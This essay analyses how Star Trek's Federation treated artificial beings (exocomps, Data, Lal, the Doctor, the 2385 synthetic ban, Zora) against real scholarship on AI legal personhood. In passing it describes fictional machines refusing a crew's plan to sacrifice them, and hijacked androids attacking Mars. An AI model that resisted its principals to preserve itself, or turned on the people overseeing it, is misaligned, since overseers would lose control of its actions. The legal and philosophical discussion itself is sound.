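| The exocomps, 2369 | Riker during the emergency, Farallon afterwards | A change of plan, then a promise | Whether the crew could use them as bombs | A chance to refuse the mission, and better treatment while Farallon was unsure what they were | Farallon, or anyone who took over her project |
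| The Doctor, about 2377 | An arbitrator | A ruling in a publishing dispute | Whether he controlled his novel | Rights as an "artist", with no finding that he was a person | A court, or the Federation by law |
| The ban, 2385 | The Federation, through a body nobody names | Apparently a law, perhaps with a treaty | What to do about synthetics after Mars | No new synthetics, and disassembly for active androids | The Federation, perhaps only with its treaty partners |
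| Coppelius, 2399 | The Federation, with Riker announcing it | A protectorate | Whose claim to the planet came first | Defence against the Romulans | The Federation |
| The repeal, 2399 | The Federation, again through an unnamed body | Unknown | Whether the ban should continue | Synthetics became legal again | The Federation |
| Zora, 32nd century | Kovich, with her commanders' approval needed for the post | An official finding, then an oath | Whether she could stay in her ship | An exemption from the rule on integrated AI, and a place in Starfleet | Probably Starfleet |

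Before 2385, each decision in favour of an artificial being concerned one individual or a few machines on one station. The ban that year was the first decision about synthetics as a class.

Lal's prospects on appeal were also worse than Picard suggested, because he would have been appealing to people who had backed his opponent. He threatened to take her case to the highest level of Starfleet, but according to Memory Alpha's *The Offspring*, Haftel had already discussed her with Starfleet Command and arrived with the authority to remove her.

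### Two readings of the record

Picard and B'Elanna Torres both talk as if Data, at least, already had full rights. If they are correct and other androids had the same rights, the Federation later took them away.

In the dialogue TrekCore reproduces, Picard tells Haftel that the androids' "rights and privileges in our society have been defined" and that he helped to define them. His claim is about society, so it is broader than a rule that Starfleet may not mistreat its own officers. Haftel disagrees with him about Lal but answers by stressing her importance for research, and never denies that such rights exist.

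In "Prototype", a 1996 episode of *Voyager* set about seven years after Data's hearing, Torres repairs a robot, Automated Unit 3947, that the crew found drifting in space, and describes her society to it. In the passage Memory Alpha quotes, she says that the robots people use are "servants in a manner of speaking" but aren't sentient. The exception is Data, who "is treated the same as any Human". DeCandido takes this to mean that Data has the same rights as organic beings.

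Torres is in some ways a better witness than Picard, because she had no part in the hearing and isn't arguing for anyone. She still treats Data's position as common knowledge. Beliefs like hers can have legal weight. English courts, for example, sometimes hold a public body to its settled practice, or at least require it to consult the people affected before changing it. If the Federation had treated androids as equals for twenty years, it would have owed them an explanation in 2385 even without a statute.

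Torres describes how people treat one android, Data. TrekToday's reviewer notes that she knows his legal status but seems unaware of the dispute over Lal. Torres also leaves out the exocomps, whose case was three years old, and the holographic Doctor, who had just helped her repair the robot. If she worked with the Doctor every day and didn't count him as a sentient artificial being, the general belief she reports covered only Data.

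On the other reading, nobody ever granted artificial beings general rights, so no existing right stood in the way of the ban. The ruling on Data applied only to him, the dispute over Lal ended without a decision, and Farallon's promise would last only until she decided about the exocomps.

Memory Beta, an encyclopedia of licensed fiction, has an entry for a Declaration of Rights of Artificial Life Forms, an amendment to the Federation's founding articles. Such a law would have made a difference, but the series and films show nothing like it in the Federation. They do show a general rule on the homeworld of the Kyrians and Vaskans, two peoples in a distant part of the galaxy. Memory Alpha reports that by the 31st century, artificial lifeforms there, including holograms, counted as "sentient and responsible for their actions".

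The second reading fits the decisions better, but it can understate the ban's harm. Before 2385, even an artificial being with no recognized rights could bring a claim. Data and the Doctor both did, and each won something. Louvois's reasons were not specific to Data, so another court would have had to explain why the next android deserved less. The order to disassemble active androids closed that route to everyone who had not yet taken it.

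### Lal in 2386

If Data and Haftel had saved Lal, she would have been about twenty in 2386, a year into the ban. By then, Data had been dead for seven years and Picard had left Starfleet. The ban would almost certainly have covered her, because she was an android with a positronic brain. She could have passed for human in a crowd, but according to Memory Alpha, sensors inside Federation starships can identify artificial lifeforms.

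If the first reading is right, the Federation has revoked a right that Lal already held. She could quote Picard, who was talking about her when he said that the androids' rights had been defined. But when an official asked for the definition, she could produce only Louvois's ruling on Data. Her own record might help more. If she had spent twenty years working, signing contracts and renting a home without objection, she could argue that the Federation had accepted her as a person in practice. That would be a good reason to give her notice and a hearing, but it might not be enough to defeat a law that applied to every android.

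If the second reading is right, Lal has no earlier right to defend and must win one. Louvois freed Data because she couldn't rule out that he had a soul, and the same doubt applies to Lal. Lal would have better evidence than Data had, since Starfleet's own specialist accepted that she was sentient and then worked for hours to save her life.

Lal's difficulty would be getting a hearing in time. Starfleet left Data intact until Louvois ruled, but an order to disassemble active androids allows no such delay, and nobody mentions a court that could suspend it. During Data's hearing, as DeCandido recounts, Riker removed Data's forearm and then switched him off to make his point. An official could switch Lal off before she had said anything, and someone else would have to argue for turning her back on. Even if she won, the government could reply that a law from 2385 overrides a military legal officer's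 reasoning from 2365.

Data's claim as Lal's father was her best protection in 2366, but it would not have protected her by 2386. Data was dead by then, and at twenty she would have been too old for a parent to decide where she lived. Growing up normally gives a person more control over her life, but it would have deprived Lal of the argument that eventually moved Haftel.

A Starfleet commission would not make Lal legal under the ban on synthetics. Data had hoped that she would enter the Academy, and as an officer she would have colleagues, a service record and perhaps a captain willing to defend her. But Picard could resist Haftel because Haftel had given an order, which a more senior officer might have withdrawn. A captain has no such power over Federation law, though he could hide Lal at the risk of his career.

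The ban applied to androids whether or not they were dangerous, and no character mentions an exception for one who could prove that she was safe. Lal's most persuasive argument, that she posed no danger, would therefore fail. Her mind came from Data's and had never used the A500's faulty operating system, so the government would have no reason to fear her even if its finding about Mars was entirely correct.

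If existing citizens kept their rights, as Christopher L. Bennett suggests they may have, she would have one more defence. She would first have to prove that she was a citizen, and no episode shows anyone registering her birth. Without papers, she might do better to leave the Federation, as Maddox did.

### Status conferred and status recognized

The importance of Lal's missing papers would depend on whether registration makes someone a legal person or only records that she is one. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) discuss this difference in real law in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* They quote a United Nations definition of legal identity as an individual's basic characteristics, such as name, sex, and place and date of birth, which an authority registers. Lal could supply all of these, including a sex she chose herself.

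Alexander and colleagues divide legal persons into two kinds. A company is a fictional person, created by law, usually to organize the rights and duties of the people behind it. A human being is a non-fictional person, whose standing rests on what she is. The law recognizes that standing, and her birth certificate records a fact that was already true.

This affects what the state may take back. A court can disregard a company to hold its owners liable, or dissolve it. As the article puts it, "What the law brings into being by decree, it can take away." But international law rarely allows a state to cancel a human being's legal identity, and then only if some form of it survives elsewhere. Losing it is worse than losing citizenship, because legal identity gives access to basic protections such as the right to life and freedom from slavery.

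Alexander and colleagues argue against giving an artificial being the lesser status first and improving it later, because a company doesn't become a human being by acquiring more rights. They point out that even when a river has legal personality, the legal person is an organization of humans with duties towards the river, not the river itself. A legislature could abolish that organization and the river would still exist.

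This makes Picard's unbroadcast line about "a little legal fiction" look like a risky defence of Data. It would have won the case without a finding about his mind, but it would also have compared him to the kind of person a government may dissolve. Louvois's speech in the finished episode treats legal standing as both granted and recognised. She says that she has to "give him the freedom" to explore whether he has a soul, which implies that the freedom is hers to give. But her reason is that he may already have one, in which case she would only be acknowledging what she owed him.

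Haftel's dispute with Picard has the same ambiguity. Picard says that Lal has rights because she is a living, sentient being, an argument that would protect her even if nobody had ruled on androids before. He then adds that he helped define those rights. That argument depends on what Louvois decided, and her ruling gave it only weak support.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, similarly distinguishes instrumental reasons for legal personality, such as business convenience, from inherent ones, such as moral worth. He is less confident that moral worth alone protects anyone. He argues that recognition in practice remains "in the gift of the state", whatever an entity deserves, and he treats the recognition of women, indigenous peoples and minorities as a political achievement.

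The Federation did not have to revoke the A500s' legal identity, because it had never accepted that they had one. Even a state that is barred from withdrawing recognition can deny that there was ever anyone to recognize. The best protection against this is a formal finding on that question, made before the state has a reason to want a different answer, but Louvois had avoided making one about Data.

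Kovich found that Zora was a new life form before anyone offered her a post in Starfleet, so that finding should stand even if Starfleet dismissed her. Her place in Discovery is less secure, because it depends on an exemption and an oath.

The oath also answers an objection that courts have raised in real cases. Chesterman describes lawsuits over two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, whose lawyers asked courts to treat them as persons so that they could challenge their captivity. The courts refused, reasoning that rights depend on having duties under a social contract. Critics replied that infants and people in comas have no such duties and are still persons. Zora would pass the courts' test because she has accepted duties, but Lal, at two weeks old, would have had to rely on the critics' argument.

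Picard also connects rights with duties, though he doesn't make one depend on the other. In Trek Report's account of the finale, he says of the androids on Coppelius that to be alive is "a responsibility, as well as a right". He is explaining why someone has to teach them, but he defends them before anyone has taught them.

Chesterman observes that the circle of legal persons widens slowly but "rarely shrinks". If androids had general rights in 2366, the ban shrank the circle; otherwise, it kept them outside it. He also considers laws against making self-aware machines, which would spare a state from deciding what it owes them, but warns that prohibition could drive the work underground or offshore. Maddox took his work to Coppelius, and the Federation still had to decide what it owed Soji.

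Alexander and colleagues would keep treating present AI systems as objects rather than persons. They tentatively favour recognising some future systems that closely resemble humans as persons, mainly because treating such systems as objects would make the law contradict itself. They don't assume that these systems would be sentient. Chesterman thinks that most states could grant AI legal personality but none has to, and that for now all should refrain.

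Alexander and colleagues describe how the law of slavery treated people as persons in some respects and objects in others, and argue that the arrangement was untenable. Their argument from contradiction fits the Federation well, though they have real courts in mind. Before the hearing, Starfleet had decorated Data as an officer and then claimed him as property. By 2399 the Federation employed a hologram in its archive while forbidding anyone to build an android.

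### What made the ban possible

Several conditions helped turn the Federation against synthetics in 2385. Each was also present in a case that ended better, so none explains the ban by itself.

Artificial beings had always depended on particular people to defend them, and for twenty years this had worked fairly well. In "Author, Author", the Doctor offends his crew with a novel about thinly disguised versions of them. DeCandido describes Captain Janeway as furious when she finishes it, but once it is clear that the publisher has violated the Doctor's rights, she vigorously defends him. Tuvok, the ship's security officer, acts as his advocate. As far as viewers know, the Doctor keeps what they win for him. This dependence became dangerous once the defenders were gone. By 2385 Data was dead, and Picard resigned over the Romulans soon after the attack. Neither had left a rule that others could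 apply without him.

The emergency on Mars can justify switching off the A500s on the day of the attack, but it is a much poorer explanation for a ban that was still in force fourteen years later. People in an emergency may feel that they have no time to consider the rights of artificial life, but there was time in two other emergencies. Riker was in a hurry when he planned to use the exocomps as bombs, but Data made him stop and ask them, and both stranded officers survived. Kovich's inquiry into Zora went ahead while the anomaly was still threatening inhabited worlds.

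False evidence made the ban easier to defend, because the official finding hid the hijacking of the androids. The evidence against the exocomps was also misleading, but Data repeated his test until it exposed the mistake. After Mars, nobody with enough authority seems to have been as stubborn. Memory Alpha credits the repeal to Picard's efforts in proving the hijacking, so the correction also depended on one determined advocate.

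The Federation then blamed all synthetics for what one model had done. Stamets made a similar judgment about Zora at first, fearing her partly because of Control, but he had to say so in front of her, and she could answer him. His prejudice did little damage because the inquiry was about Zora in particular, whereas the ban applied to androids whom no official had met.

Reliance on android labour is harder to assess. At Mars, Starfleet had the android workforce that Picard had warned about at Data's hearing, and the people around the androids had come to think of them as equipment. Because so many identical androids worked near the planet's defences, the Zhat Vash could also do enormous damage with one act of sabotage. But Starfleet's dependence on the A500s gave it a reason to keep them, and Jellico later complained of losing them.

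Holograms show that a government can rely on artificial workers for years without freeing or banning them. "Author, Author" ends four months after the hearing, in a facility that processes dilithium, the crystal that starship engines need. A former medical hologram of the Doctor's model, now working there, recommends the Doctor's novel to another. The arbitrator's ruling has not freed them. The Federation's need for labour may have discouraged people from asking what the A500s were, but it doesn't explain the decision to destroy them.

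No synthetic seems to have had a say in the ban. Leaving synthetics out of a decision did not guarantee a bad result for them, though. The exocomps couldn't speak at all, and they fared better than Lal, who told an admiral exactly what she wanted. The repeal is a clearer example, because it was what synthetics would have wanted even though, as far as viewers can tell, the Federation didn't consult them. In 2399 Soji mentions it only as news from elsewhere: "Now that they've lifted the ban on synthetics, I'm free to travel." But leaving synthetics out removed people with a strong reason to challenge a mistake. In 2385 the holographic Doctor could have pointed out that a fault in the A500's software proved nothing about him.
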